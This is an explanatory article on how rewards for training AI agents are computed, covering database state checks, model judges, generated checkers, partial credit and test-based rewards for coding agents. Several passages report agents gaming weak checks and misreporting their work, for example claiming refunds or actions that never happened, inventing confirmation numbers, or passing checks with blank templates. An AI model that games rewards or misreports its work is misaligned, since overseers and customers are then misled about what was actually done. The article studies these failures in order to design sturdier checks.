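# World-state checks and model judges as rewards in training AI agents

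## What a reward is based on when an agent is trained

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as by querying a database, typing commands into a terminal or clicking through a web page. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and is then adjusted to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The method is attractive because no one has to show the model the right sequence of actions. However, this makes the results depend heavily on the reward, because it is the only thing that distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

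An agent's environment is the software it acts on during training, such as a shop's database or a code repository. The world state is what the environment stores at a given moment, regardless of what anyone claims about it. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its record is the list of actions and observations.

### From a score to a changed model

Training repeats the same steps with different tasks. A program picks a task and resets the environment, and the current model attempts the task several times, with enough randomness in its choices that the runs differ. Each run gets a score. An update to the model's parameters then makes the actions in the high-scoring runs more likely and those in the low-scoring runs less likely. There are too many runs for people to grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes training a model to reason about mathematics and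 code, reports 32 questions per training step, 16 attempts at each question and 10,400 steps, or more than five million scored attempts.

Two methods of turning scores into updates dominate current practice, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The older one, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the other, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops that network and compares runs at the same task with one another. Each run receives an "advantage":

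A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here R is the run's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards of all runs in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of what the model did in that run, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, passing twice (reward 1) and failing six times (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 1.5, which divided by eight gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each fail −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *Dr. MAS* (2026) uses this version of the formula for language-model agents, dividing the squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one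 less gives +1.62 and −0.54. A pass counts for more when passes are rarer, so with one pass in eight, the pass gets +2.65 and each fail −0.38.

If all eight runs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every run. The group then provides no training signal, though it took as many runs as any other.

The formula also doesn't account for how a run got its score. In the version of GRPO that scores only results, every token the model produced in a run gets the same advantage, so when a run passes, its unnecessary steps become more likely along with the useful ones. A reward based only on the result is called an outcome reward, while a process reward scores the steps themselves. An undeserved 1 also reinforces a run as strongly as an earned one, and the effect on the trained agent depends on how often this happens and in which runs.

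When reinforcement learning was first applied to large language models at scale, with InstructGPT in 2022, the rewards came from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* still used a trained reward model. Later in 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the reward model with a checking function. The function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction-following. *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. Its developers avoided neural reward models in those subjects because they had seen such rewards lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. They kept reward models for general conversation, but used them only in the last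 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage. By 2026, verifiable rewards were also being used to train agents that change databases. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained one with an adapted form of GRPO, in which each turn earned a reward for bringing the database closer to a target state and a penalty for breaking the policy rules built into the database.

### One booking, three kinds of evidence

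For example, a customer might ask an airline's customer service agent to move her booking to the next day and refund the fare difference. The agent must leave all other bookings unchanged. The setting follows *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and works on an invented airline's database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

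After the run, a program can check the flight date in the booking table, look for a refund of the right amount, and confirm that nothing else has changed. Such a program is called a state check. Its last step tests for side effects, which are changes the agent made that the task did not ask for. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), *τ-bench* compares the final database with an annotated goal, while another benchmark, AppWorld, runs tests on the state for both completion and unintended changes. Under either method, an agent that also moved the customer's return flight would fail.

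A second language model, called a model judge, can instead read the whole conversation and every tool call from the run and decide whether the agent did the task. This record includes information the booking table lacks, such as whether the customer agreed to the new fare before the agent changed anything.

The agent's closing message, such as "Your flight is now on Wednesday, and we have refunded 40 dollars to your card," is its own account of what it did. The account may well be true, but the model can produce the same sentence whether or not a refund exists. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) compared what eight agents told customers of a simulated shop with the log of tool calls. All eight announced actions that had no matching call in the log, at rates from 0.050 to 0.158.

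Different kinds of evidence can lead to different rewards for the same run. For example, an agent might move the booking, then try to refund a card that is not in the customer's profile. The tool returns an error, as it would in *τ-bench*, but the agent still tells the customer that the refund was made. A state check fails the run because the refund is missing from the database, while a reward based on the closing message passes it. A model judge could do either, depending on whether it gives enough weight to the error message.

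Rewarding a failed run in this way is a false pass, and withholding a reward from a successful run is a false fail. State checks can make either error. If the agent had moved the booking and paid the refund correctly but never asked the customer to confirm, the tables would match the goal even though the run had broken the airline's rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 under their own reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, and give the example of an agent that issues a return without explicit confirmation.

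### Who computes the reward, and from what

Rewards differ in whether code or a model computes them, and in whether the evidence is the world state or someone's description of it. Discussions of rewards tend to mix up these two distinctions. *DeepSeekMath* divides reward functions into "Rule" and "Model", which separates them only by what computes the reward. The survey by Yang and colleagues does the same with its learned reward models, rules and language-model judges. NVIDIA's *Verification Patterns*, a documentation page for people who build training environments, mixes the two distinctions. Its "equivalence match" and "execution and state match" differ in their evidence, while its "LLM-as-judge" and "reward model" differ in the kind of model that scores.

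Keeping the questions apart gives four cases, here for the airline task:

| | Evidence: the world state | Evidence: text about the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Code computes the reward** | A program compares the final tables with the goal | A program searches the closing message for the new date and the refund sum |
| **A model computes the reward** | A judge receives the rows that changed, or has the database inspected | A judge reads the record, or only the closing message |

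*τ-bench* and *LOGIGEN* use code to check the state. Zeng and colleagues count the rows that appear in only one of two database snapshots, ignoring timestamps and automatic row numbers, and treat the task as done only when the count is zero. They prefer this to a model judge because an agent trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to hold convincing conversations without making the required change to the database. The argument is plausible, though they base it on earlier work.

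Most of the best-known "verifiable rewards" use code to check the model's text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the standard procedure for mathematics, in which the model must put its final answer in a box and a rule compares it with the known answer. This works because the answer is all the task asks for, so there is no separate outcome for the text to misreport. The airline agent's closing message, however, describes a flight and a refund that may not exist, and an agent could pass a search for "Wednesday" and "40" just by writing them. String matching is still useful for agents when the task includes telling the customer something. In one *τ-bench* task, the customer wants to know how much money she can save in two different ways, and the reward requires both "54.04" and "41.64" to appear in the agent's messages. The reward multiplies this text check by a check of the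 database, so a run must pass both.

Rewards computed by fixed rules can be perfectly reproducible and still be a poor measure of whether the agent succeeded. *C-World* (2026), a system that builds environments for computer-using agents, uses code to compute some of its rewards from execution logs. The code checks whether each tool call fits its formal specification, whether the calls came in an allowed order, and how many different sources the agent consulted. An airline agent could get full marks on all of these without changing the booking it was asked to change. *C-World* has three language models vote on completeness, using the record and the final answer.

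That vote is a model's judgment of text, and so is the score from an InstructGPT-style reward model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to score text, in this case whole records of agents' runs. One of its examples shows how much a record can contain. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the outputs. The other built a new database and never tested its query on the real one. The judge noticed the missing test from the record alone, but described it in hedged language. A record is better evidence than an agent's closing message because the tool results in it come from the environment, not the agent. But it is still a history of what the tools returned at the time, so a reader has to work out the final state from it.

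The least familiar combination is a language model that judges the state of the environment. In *Agent World Model* (2026), code compares the database before and after the run, and a language model uses the differences to judge the run. The paper's stated reason for using a model is that code alone wrongly fails some runs when the environment has flaws. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge sends a list of checks to a second agent, which inspects the live environment after the run and reports back. The verdict can be success, failure or uncertain.

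Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde drew a similar grid for their shop. They took ten questions about a finished run and labelled how each could be settled from the final cart alone, from the transcript, from the environment's state, or from everything the simulator had kept. With the final cart alone, fixed rules could settle two questions, and the other eight could not be answered. With the transcript, nine of the ten could only be inferred. The tenth, whether the agent had carried out an action it announced, could be checked because the transcript includes the tool calls. Adding the state allowed fixed rules to settle four questions. Judging whether the catalogue supports a claim about a product still required a model, even when the catalogue entry was available.

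These labels are the paper's classification, not measured error rates. The transcript condition also withheld the customer's target cart, so part of its weakness comes from that missing information rather than from the text. Any state check likewise needs a correct statement of the goal as well as access to the state.

### When a state check gives ground truth

A state check gives ground truth when the environment records the outcome, the checker can read that record, and the agent can change the record only by doing the task.

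A database check can confirm the flight date, but not whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly, because no table has a column for that. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes pass-or-fail checks of the final state as insufficient for open-ended tasks in general.

A fact can also be recorded somewhere the checker cannot reach. If an outside card processor handles refunds, the airline's own table may contain only a note that someone requested one. The processor's ledger would show whether the money moved, but a training program without access to that ledger can check only the note.

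The third condition matters because an airline agent with a terminal on the machine that stores the database could add a refund row to the table directly, and the check would pass. *τ-bench* prevents this by letting the agent reach the database only through the airline's tools, and it also hides the goal annotation. *LOGIGEN* gives the agent general tools to insert and update rows in each table, and relies on rules inside the database to reject any write that breaks the company's policy. Because no bank is involved in a simulated refund, a row that those rules accept is itself the refund.

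These measures protect the evidence, but the goal can still be wrong. If a customer would accept either a morning or an afternoon flight on Wednesday, and the goal lists only the morning one, every rebooking to the afternoon flight is wrongly marked as a failure. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each customer's instructions so that the airline's or shop's rules allowed only one final database. To find remaining ambiguities, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

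## Reading success from databases, files and application settings

A database is the easiest place to check an agent's work, because it already holds each fact as a separate value that a program can look up. In the airline example, the training program saves a copy of the database before the run. When the agent has finished, the program saves a second copy and lists every value that differs between the two. For one imaginary run, with a fare difference of 40 dollars, the list might look like this:

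| Record | Before | After | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound booking, date | Tuesday | Wednesday | Must change to Wednesday |
| Outbound booking, fare | 240 dollars | 200 dollars | Must change to 200 dollars |
| Payments | No refund | Refund of 40 dollars | Must appear |
| Outbound booking, last modified | 09:00 | 09:14 | May change |
| Return booking, date | Sunday | Monday | Must not change |

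The customer got what she asked for, but the agent also moved her return flight, so the run fails. More formally, let D be the set of differences, M the set of changes that the task requires, and A the set of further changes that do no harm, such as a new modification time. The run passes if

M ⊆ D and D ⊆ M ∪ A

M ⊆ D means that every required change happened, and D ⊆ M ∪ A means that any other change was one the designer allows. A checker that tests only M ⊆ D would pass the run in the table.

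Computing D is mechanical. Most of the difficulty is in specifying M and A for thousands of tasks without rejecting legitimate solutions or accepting wrong ones.

### Specifying the goal

*τ-bench* defines the goal of each task with a reference solution, which is a list of the tool calls that would change the database correctly. A program runs these calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. Yao and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison for customer service agents in 2024. It saves a lot of work because nobody has to list what must stay the same. The comparison also catches changes that the reference solution doesn't make. The agent can take any route to the goal and look up as much as it likes, because lookups don't change the tables.

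However, any ambiguity left in a task then produces false fails. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated a later version of the benchmark into Japanese and checked its airline and retail tasks by hand and with test runs. They found about 10% of these tasks were still invalid after earlier revisions. In some, the customer had several payment cards and her instructions lacked the information needed to choose among them. The agent had to pick one, and the run passed only if that choice matched the reference solution. In training, an agent would be rewarded on such a task for guessing the annotator's choice.

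These faults limited the scores of strong models most. Yano and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each version of six airline tasks, and it passed 5 of 18 attempts on the English originals and 14 of 18 on the repaired Japanese versions. The language changed along with the repair, but the model scored lower in Japanese than in English on the airline tasks that needed no repair, so the language probably doesn't explain the gain.

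Handwritten tests can accept several outcomes. For the airline customer, a test could accept any Wednesday flight in the same cabin, as long as the refund matches the fare of the flight the agent chose. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark set in simulated everyday apps, takes this approach, including for side effects. But such tests are only as complete as their writers make them, and building the tests and the apps takes a lot of work. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, cite the AppWorld developers' own figures: about 60,000 lines of code for the engine that runs the apps, 40,000 for the benchmark, and some 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months. Much of that work went into building the apps, which a team training agents on existing software could skip. Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, use the figures to argue for their own method, which takes less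 work.

A language model can also write the checking code. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to write it for the 10,000 tasks of Agent World Model. For each task, GPT-5 wrote a Python function that returns the changed records and the expected outcome. It also wrote success and failure criteria in plain language, which a model judge applies to the function's output.

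A characteristic weakness of generated checkers is that they may test only whether a run is consistent with itself. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a paper on agents that work across several desktop applications, examined 135 generated checkers that had already been accepted for use and found that 76 referred only to values computed during the run.

For example, a checker for the airline task might require the refund to equal the old fare minus the new fare, and read the new fare from the agent's booking. Suppose the old fare was 240 dollars, and the agent books the wrong Wednesday flight for 210 dollars and refunds 30. The run passes because 240 − 210 = 30. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* addresses this by freezing the intermediate values, so that the checker takes them from the reference solution and only the final outputs from the run. The correct flight costs 200 dollars, so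 the frozen checker expects a refund of 240 − 200 = 40 and rejects the 30. Freezing makes the checker stricter, but brings back some of the rigidity of a single reference solution.

### Building software with a readable state

Checking gets easier when the same team builds both the software and the checks. Agent World Model consists of 1,000 small applications, each of which stores its data in SQLite, a database system that keeps everything in one file. Wang and colleagues started from 100 popular domain names and had GPT-5 expand them into 1,000 scenarios, such as a shop or a booking system for a clinic. The model then wrote ten tasks for each scenario and based the database design on them. If a task is to cancel an order, for instance, the model creates an orders table with a status column that the checker can read later.

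The model then filled the tables with sample data, specified the agent's tools, and wrote the code that runs them. The average application has 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues put the cost of generating 100 samples at $57.09, of which $23.74 went to the tool specifications and only $2.21 to the checking code. At that price, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to writing a checker.

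The quality of the result is harder to establish. At each stage, the pipeline runs the new code and returns any error message to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix the problem. The pipeline also accepts a database in which up to 10% of the tables or data insertions fail. This procedure finds code that crashes but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, does not check for code that runs and does the wrong thing.

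Two language models reviewed 100 of the applications to estimate the bug rate. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of them and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 83%. Many of the bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs, so the share of tasks that bugs make impossible is more relevant. GPT-5.1 estimated this share at 14.0% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 11.5%. For EnvScaler, another set of generated environments, their estimates were 57.1% and 46.8%. These figures are all rough because they rely on models' judgments of code. During training, about 4% of runs hit an error in the environment.

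Wang and colleagues warn that blocked tasks give the agent false negative signals. But under GRPO, a task that fails in every run only wastes computing time, because the group provides no signal. A tool that breaks only some runs does more damage, because training then pushes the agent away from whatever those runs had in common. Depending on model size, 24% to 28% of the training tasks never had a successful run. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some of them may be broken.

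Two examples show what a database comparison can and can't do. In one, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate of an event and add a session to the duplicate. Each call succeeded, so the record of the run looked fine, but the database showed that the original event had not changed. In the other, the agent asked the application to create a routine, and the databases before and after were identical. A checker that expected a difference would have marked the run as a failure. The record showed that the request was idempotent, meaning it could succeed without changing anything, and that the agent had done its job. The model judge is meant to prevent such false failures. In training experiments, combining it with the code checker produced better agents than using the code checker alone.

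Readable state also makes large-scale training practical. Each training step ran 1,024 copies of the applications in parallel, each with its own database file, so one run's changes could not appear in another run's comparison. Wang and colleagues trained on 526 of the applications. An 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 26.4% to 33.5% on *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, without having trained on its tasks. In a test with a smaller model, training on only ten applications made the agent considerably worse.

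### Goals that an earlier run has reached

If an earlier run has reached a goal, that goal is known to be achievable. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to create training tasks without anyone writing instructions or checkers. A program takes random valid actions in an environment and records what it observes. It discards error messages and other uninformative observations, repeats each remaining sequence of actions three times from the same starting point, and keeps only the observations that appear every time. Each of these becomes a goal. The agent starts where the program started, receives the target observation, and has to find its own way there. After every step, a rule compares the current observation with the target and gives a reward of 1 if they match, ignoring minor formatting differences.

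This removes a common source of error, a mismatch between the goal and the check, because both are the same piece of text. But the rule compares observations, which may show only part of the state. Lei and colleagues chose this method because the full state of many environments is inaccessible. In the airline example, the target might be a page that shows the Wednesday booking. An agent that also moved the return flight could reach the same page and still match the target exactly. The method also doesn't account for what a person would want, so Lei and colleagues use it as preparation for ordinary training on human-specified tasks.

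Lei and colleagues tested the preparation in two text-based environments, ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments. On its own, the preparation raised the average success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 33.5% to 44.9% in ALFWorld, but lowered it from 23.6% to 21.0% in ScienceWorld. The benefit was clearer after ordinary training. The model then reached 55.5% in ScienceWorld with the preparation and 49.6% without it, and 92.0% in ALFWorld with the preparation and 86.1% without it. The prepared models had received more training in total because the researchers did not try to match the amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the type of goal.

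### Desktops, phones and websites

Few developers design their software to make an agent's results easy to check. If a user asks an agent to bookmark a page, switch off a plugin and export a spreadsheet, the results end up in a browser profile, a settings file and a folder, in three different formats. Whoever writes the checker has to work out where each result is stored and how to read it.

For desktop agents, the usual approach follows OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate ordinary applications through the screen. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes OSWorld-style checks as small programs that open the agent's output and test it, for instance by looking for a file, comparing totals or checking the order of rows. Each task needs its own checking logic, which limits how many tasks a team can produce by hand.

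*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work for 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent first lists the kinds of state that a program could inspect, then writes an average of 17.7 commands to read them. Some commands use a browser's debugging interface, which gives developers access to open pages. Others use D-Bus, a system that Linux programs use to exchange messages, or UNO, the programming interface of the LibreOffice office suite. Many applications keep their profiles in SQLite databases, which a command can query directly. For the rest, it may be enough to parse a saved file. An edit that exists only in memory won't appear in that file, so the checking program tries to save open documents at the end of a run. This means an agent that forgot to save may still pass.

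Each command is first tested against the real application. A capable agent then attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and a language model judges the results criterion by criterion. Where the model and the checking code disagree, the system decides which is wrong. If it finds the code at fault, it revises the code and reruns it on the same saved state, leaving the task and the expected outcome unchanged. This process can correct wrong assumptions about where an application keeps its data, but it can't find errors that the code and the model share. If the system wrongly faults the code, the revision will also introduce the model's mistake into the checker. Wei and colleagues report that their finished checkers agree with human judgments more closely than a model judge does.

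A task in OpenComputer has 6.9 checks on average, and the reward is the fraction that pass:

R = checks passed / total checks

The average reward was much higher than the share of tasks completed. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks but had an average reward of 88.4%. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, completed 7.8% and had an average reward of 31.7%.

Partial credit is useful in GRPO because it can provide a training signal even when every run in a group fails. Suppose a task has seven checks, and four runs pass 6, 6, 3 and 3 of them. The mean reward is 4.5/7 and the standard deviation is 1.5/7, so the better runs have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. The agent learns to do more of the task, but training also reinforces two runs that failed it. If the check those two runs miss is the refund, and no other run in the group passes it, the reward doesn't distinguish an agent that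 is close to success from one that has learned to skip the refund.

Partial credit can also reward the starting state, because checks that only confirm that a file exists or that part of it is intact pass before the agent has done anything. Shi and colleagues report that, under such weak checks, agents can submit blank templates or unedited original files and still score over 80%. Running the checker on the untouched environment reveals this unearned credit, and subtracting that baseline from every score would remove it.

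Websites and phone apps are also hard to check because their data often sits on someone else's server. A trainer can watch an agent book a flight on a real airline's website, but can't query the airline's tables afterwards. Many services also have no public programming interface, and thousands of practice bookings would be unwelcome even if the site allowed them. WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, avoids these problems by running its own copies of websites, so its checkers can read the data behind the pages. Wei and colleagues mention two recent systems that go further. InfiniteWeb generates working websites together with tests for each task, and GUI-Genesis rebuilds mobile apps as lightweight web pages whose code can compute a reward.

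A checker can also read the traffic between the browser and the server. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a revised release of WebArena, scores runs from structured answers and network events, and can do so from a saved trace without running the websites. A request to change a booking, followed by a reply that confirms the change, is much stronger evidence than a screenshot. But it is still only indirect evidence of what the booking table contains, and a later request could have undone the change, so the checker has to consider the whole trace.

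Chuang and colleagues do without a database. Language models play the customer and the tools, and another model reads the conversation and tool calls to infer what the database would contain. A judge compares this inferred "proxy state" with the expected final state, and agrees with human experts more than 90% of the time. This can be set up quickly, even for tools that are still under development. But mistakes in the proxy state lead to mistakes in the reward, and there is no stored record to correct them.

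### Wrong work that passes, right work that fails

Developers commonly test a new checker by giving it a correct solution, which shows that it can accept one. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI also tested whether checkers could reject an incorrect solution. They used coding models to generate 603 checkers for office tasks, and every one gave the reference answer full marks. Then they took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document, an error that would make the document useless to a client. None of the 38 checkers failed the document. Twenty-five still gave it a perfect 1.0, and the other 13 lowered the score by 0.4% to 10.7%.

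The two outcomes have different causes. In the 25 perfect scores, no check compared the number with the right value in a way that affected the result. In the other 13 cases, a check did register the error, but it was one item among many in a weighted average. An agent trained on such a reward would lose almost nothing by getting the main figure wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend combining partial credit with what they call hard gates, so that a failed check on an essential fact fails the whole document:

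R = G × (weighted share of checks passed)

Here G is 1 if every essential check passes and 0 otherwise. They also recommend corrupting the reference answer as a routine test of each new checker, which takes little work because the reference answer already exists.

Scale has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells training environments and its post presents its own method of building checkers as the answer. The post also gives no details of how the 38 tasks were chosen, and its figures cover checkers from only one pipeline. Even so, if the tasks were a random sample, zero out of 38 would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than 8% of the pipeline's checkers would fail a document with a wrong key figure.

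False fails tend to come from checks that fit one expected solution too closely. In an OSWorld 2.0 task that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar, and it gets zero if its route, formatting or timing differs slightly from the expected solution. Another task asks for a checklist based on ten files and compares the result with a reference file in a single yes-or-no test. One of the best models scored 0 on it while two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign of a flawed check, but the stronger model may have just made a mistake, and one task isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

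Larger audits give a better idea of how common these faults are. *WebArena Verified*, the paper behind ServiceNow's release, covers all 812 WebArena tasks. The auditors clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected evaluations that did not fit their tasks. They also replaced substring matching, in which a program searches the answer for an expected piece of text, with comparisons that account for the type of value. Substring matching can reject a correct answer, as when a search for "1200" misses "1,200", or accept a wrong one, as when a search for "40" matches "140". For tasks that change something, the new version checks the state behind the website. For the auditors' one baseline agent, false fails fell by about 11%.

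The *τ-bench* tasks have also gone through several rounds of correction. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says it has added a broad set of community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and a version with corrected tasks came out in March 2026. Yano and colleagues found a different kind of error in the scoring code. When a model returned an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the benchmark treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the run out of the average if the problem persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. A training program must also decide how to count runs that end without a usable final state. If it discards them all, it never penalizes the agent for breaking off a difficult task.

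An agent that does everything right can also fail because the database doesn't match the conversation. To compare with a carefully localized Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano and colleagues made another by machine translation alone. Its customers gave their names in Japanese script while the database still had them in English, so lookups failed. Some tools also expected English arguments although their descriptions were in Japanese. In 342 retail runs with the model GLM-5.2, a judge blamed the benchmark for 54 failures, compared with 4 in the localized version. Such faults in the environment make the reward as wrong as faults in the checker would.

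### What the end state leaves out

Even a perfect comparison of databases covers only what the databases contain. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined whether agents had also behaved properly during the *τ-bench* runs they passed. They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then read the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript of each run, and looked for violations. Some concerned actions, such as making a change that the company's rules did not permit. Others concerned what the agent told the customer, such as misstating the policy, inventing a price or a confirmation number, claiming to have done something it had not done, or leaving a question unanswered.

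Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the passes contained at least one violation. With the extra checks, the share of tasks on which the models passed all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%. These figures depend on the judgment of GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and confirmed that the models fail in different ways, but they also found faults in the tasks themselves. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few unusual cases.

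In the airline example, two agents could leave identical tables even if one told the customer that her refund would take three days and the other promised it within the hour. The tables also don't record the customer's consent or the order of events. An agent that cancels the old booking before securing a seat on the new flight takes a risk, but the tables won't show it if the seat is still available. Similarly, an agent that makes a private folder public for ten minutes and then closes it leaves the permissions as they were.

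Designers can recover some of this by storing more. If the environment logs every write with a timestamp, a program can check the order of the changes and find those the agent later reversed. Rules inside the database, like those in *LOGIGEN*, can block a forbidden change when the agent attempts it. A tool could also require the agent to record the customer's consent before changing a booking. But the agent would fill in that record itself, so the database can't confirm that the customer agreed. A person or a model has to read the conversation to check.

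A task that only reads data should leave the database unchanged, so the checker has to look at the agent's reply. If the customer asks which of two flights is cheaper, a wrong answer or no answer leaves the database in the same state as a correct one. The checker can still use the database to establish the correct answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to summarize the bids on an auction item, and the code could confirm the statistics from the stored records. This works when the answer is a number or a name. *WebArena Verified* makes the check more dependable by requiring answers in a fixed format with explicit status codes.

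Requests that the agent should refuse have the same problem. If the airline's rules forbid a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the check, and so does one that explains the rule.

Many builders of training environments avoid these cases. Wang and colleagues filtered out scenarios that mainly involve reading, such as news sites, and included no tasks that call for a refusal. They also penalized runs in which the agent made no real use of its tools. After training, their 8-billion-parameter agent's score on a benchmark category that tests for hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8, and they suspect this penalty was the reason.

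## Tests and repository state as the reward for coding agents

For a coding agent, the world state is a repository, the folder of source files that make up a program. Training setups check the repository by running tests, which are short programs that call part of the code with known inputs and compare the result with an expected one. Comparing the repository with a reference copy, as *τ-bench* does with a database, would be unreliable because two programmers who fix the same bug rarely write the same lines.

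### From a repaired bug to a reward

The usual method comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark based on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it, and it often contains new tests as well as the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark uses these tests. As a training task, the procedure is as follows:

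1. A program takes the repository as it was just before the fix and builds it in a container, an isolated environment with the software versions that the project needs.
2. It runs the tests on the old code, applies the human fix (known as the gold patch, a patch being a set of edits to files), and runs them again.
3. It keeps the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, called fail-to-pass tests. It also keeps tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, which catch damage to other features.
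4. The agent receives the issue and the old repository, but not the tests that will grade it.
5. When the agent has finished, the program applies its patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs both sets of tests.

If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, the reward is

R = 1 if the patched code passes every test in F ∪ P, and R = 0 otherwise

The tests stay hidden because an agent that could read them could write code that works only for the tested inputs.

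Suppose an airline's program has a function called `find_flights`, which lists the flights on a given day but crashes if there are none. According to the issue, it should return an empty list instead. The programmer who fixed the bug moved the search into a new function, `lookup_day`, which returns an empty list on such days. The hidden tests could be written in two versions, A and B. Each checks that `find_flights` still returns both flights on a day with two. For a day without flights, version A calls `find_flights`, while version B calls `lookup_day`.

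| Patch | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's own fix | Pass | Pass |
| A correct fix inside `find_flights`, with no new function | Pass | Fail |
| A patch that catches every error and returns an empty list | Pass | Fail |

The last patch is wrong. If the connection to the database breaks, customers will see a day without flights instead of an error message. Version A wrongly passes this patch because it has no test for a lost connection. Version B wrongly fails the correct second patch because its over-specific test calls a function that the issue never mentions.

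Both versions would pass step 3. In version B, the test for empty days fails on the old code only because `lookup_day` doesn't exist yet, and the program counts it as a normal fail-to-pass test. The procedure runs the tests only on the broken code and the human fix, so it doesn't show how they would grade any other patch, and the agent will almost always write a different one.

### Producing tasks in bulk

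GitHub holds an enormous number of past changes, but *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a small fraction of them yield useful tasks with working checks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with about 236,000 commits, or saved changes to a repository, and keeping between 30,000 and 60,000. The developers required the gold patch to pass the tests and an empty patch to fail them, and also selected for popular repositories and good code. During reinforcement learning, each repository's tests served directly as a pass-or-fail reward.

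Much of the work goes into building old software so that it runs. A project from several years ago may need library versions that conflict with newer software. Developers now give much of this job to agents, but according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a pipeline that checks only exit codes (numbers that signal whether a program succeeded) or superficial logs can accept an environment that never runs the intended tests. Beam's developers therefore sent their tasks through the same submission and grading steps that training would use (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Even widely used tasks can break on a different machine. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page excludes 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably, for instance because a test needs network access. In training, a task like this could fail every patch, including correct ones.

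The other way to produce tasks is to plant bugs. A program or a language model damages working code, and the pipeline keeps the change if some existing tests now fail. The failing tests become the fail-to-pass tests, the undamaged code is the gold patch, and a model writes the issue. One container can serve many tasks, which saves most of the work of building containers. Planted bugs should also cause fewer false fails of the `lookup_day` kind, because the tests were written for functions that already exist in the repository. However, the tests can still miss wrong patches, and a planted bug may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make.

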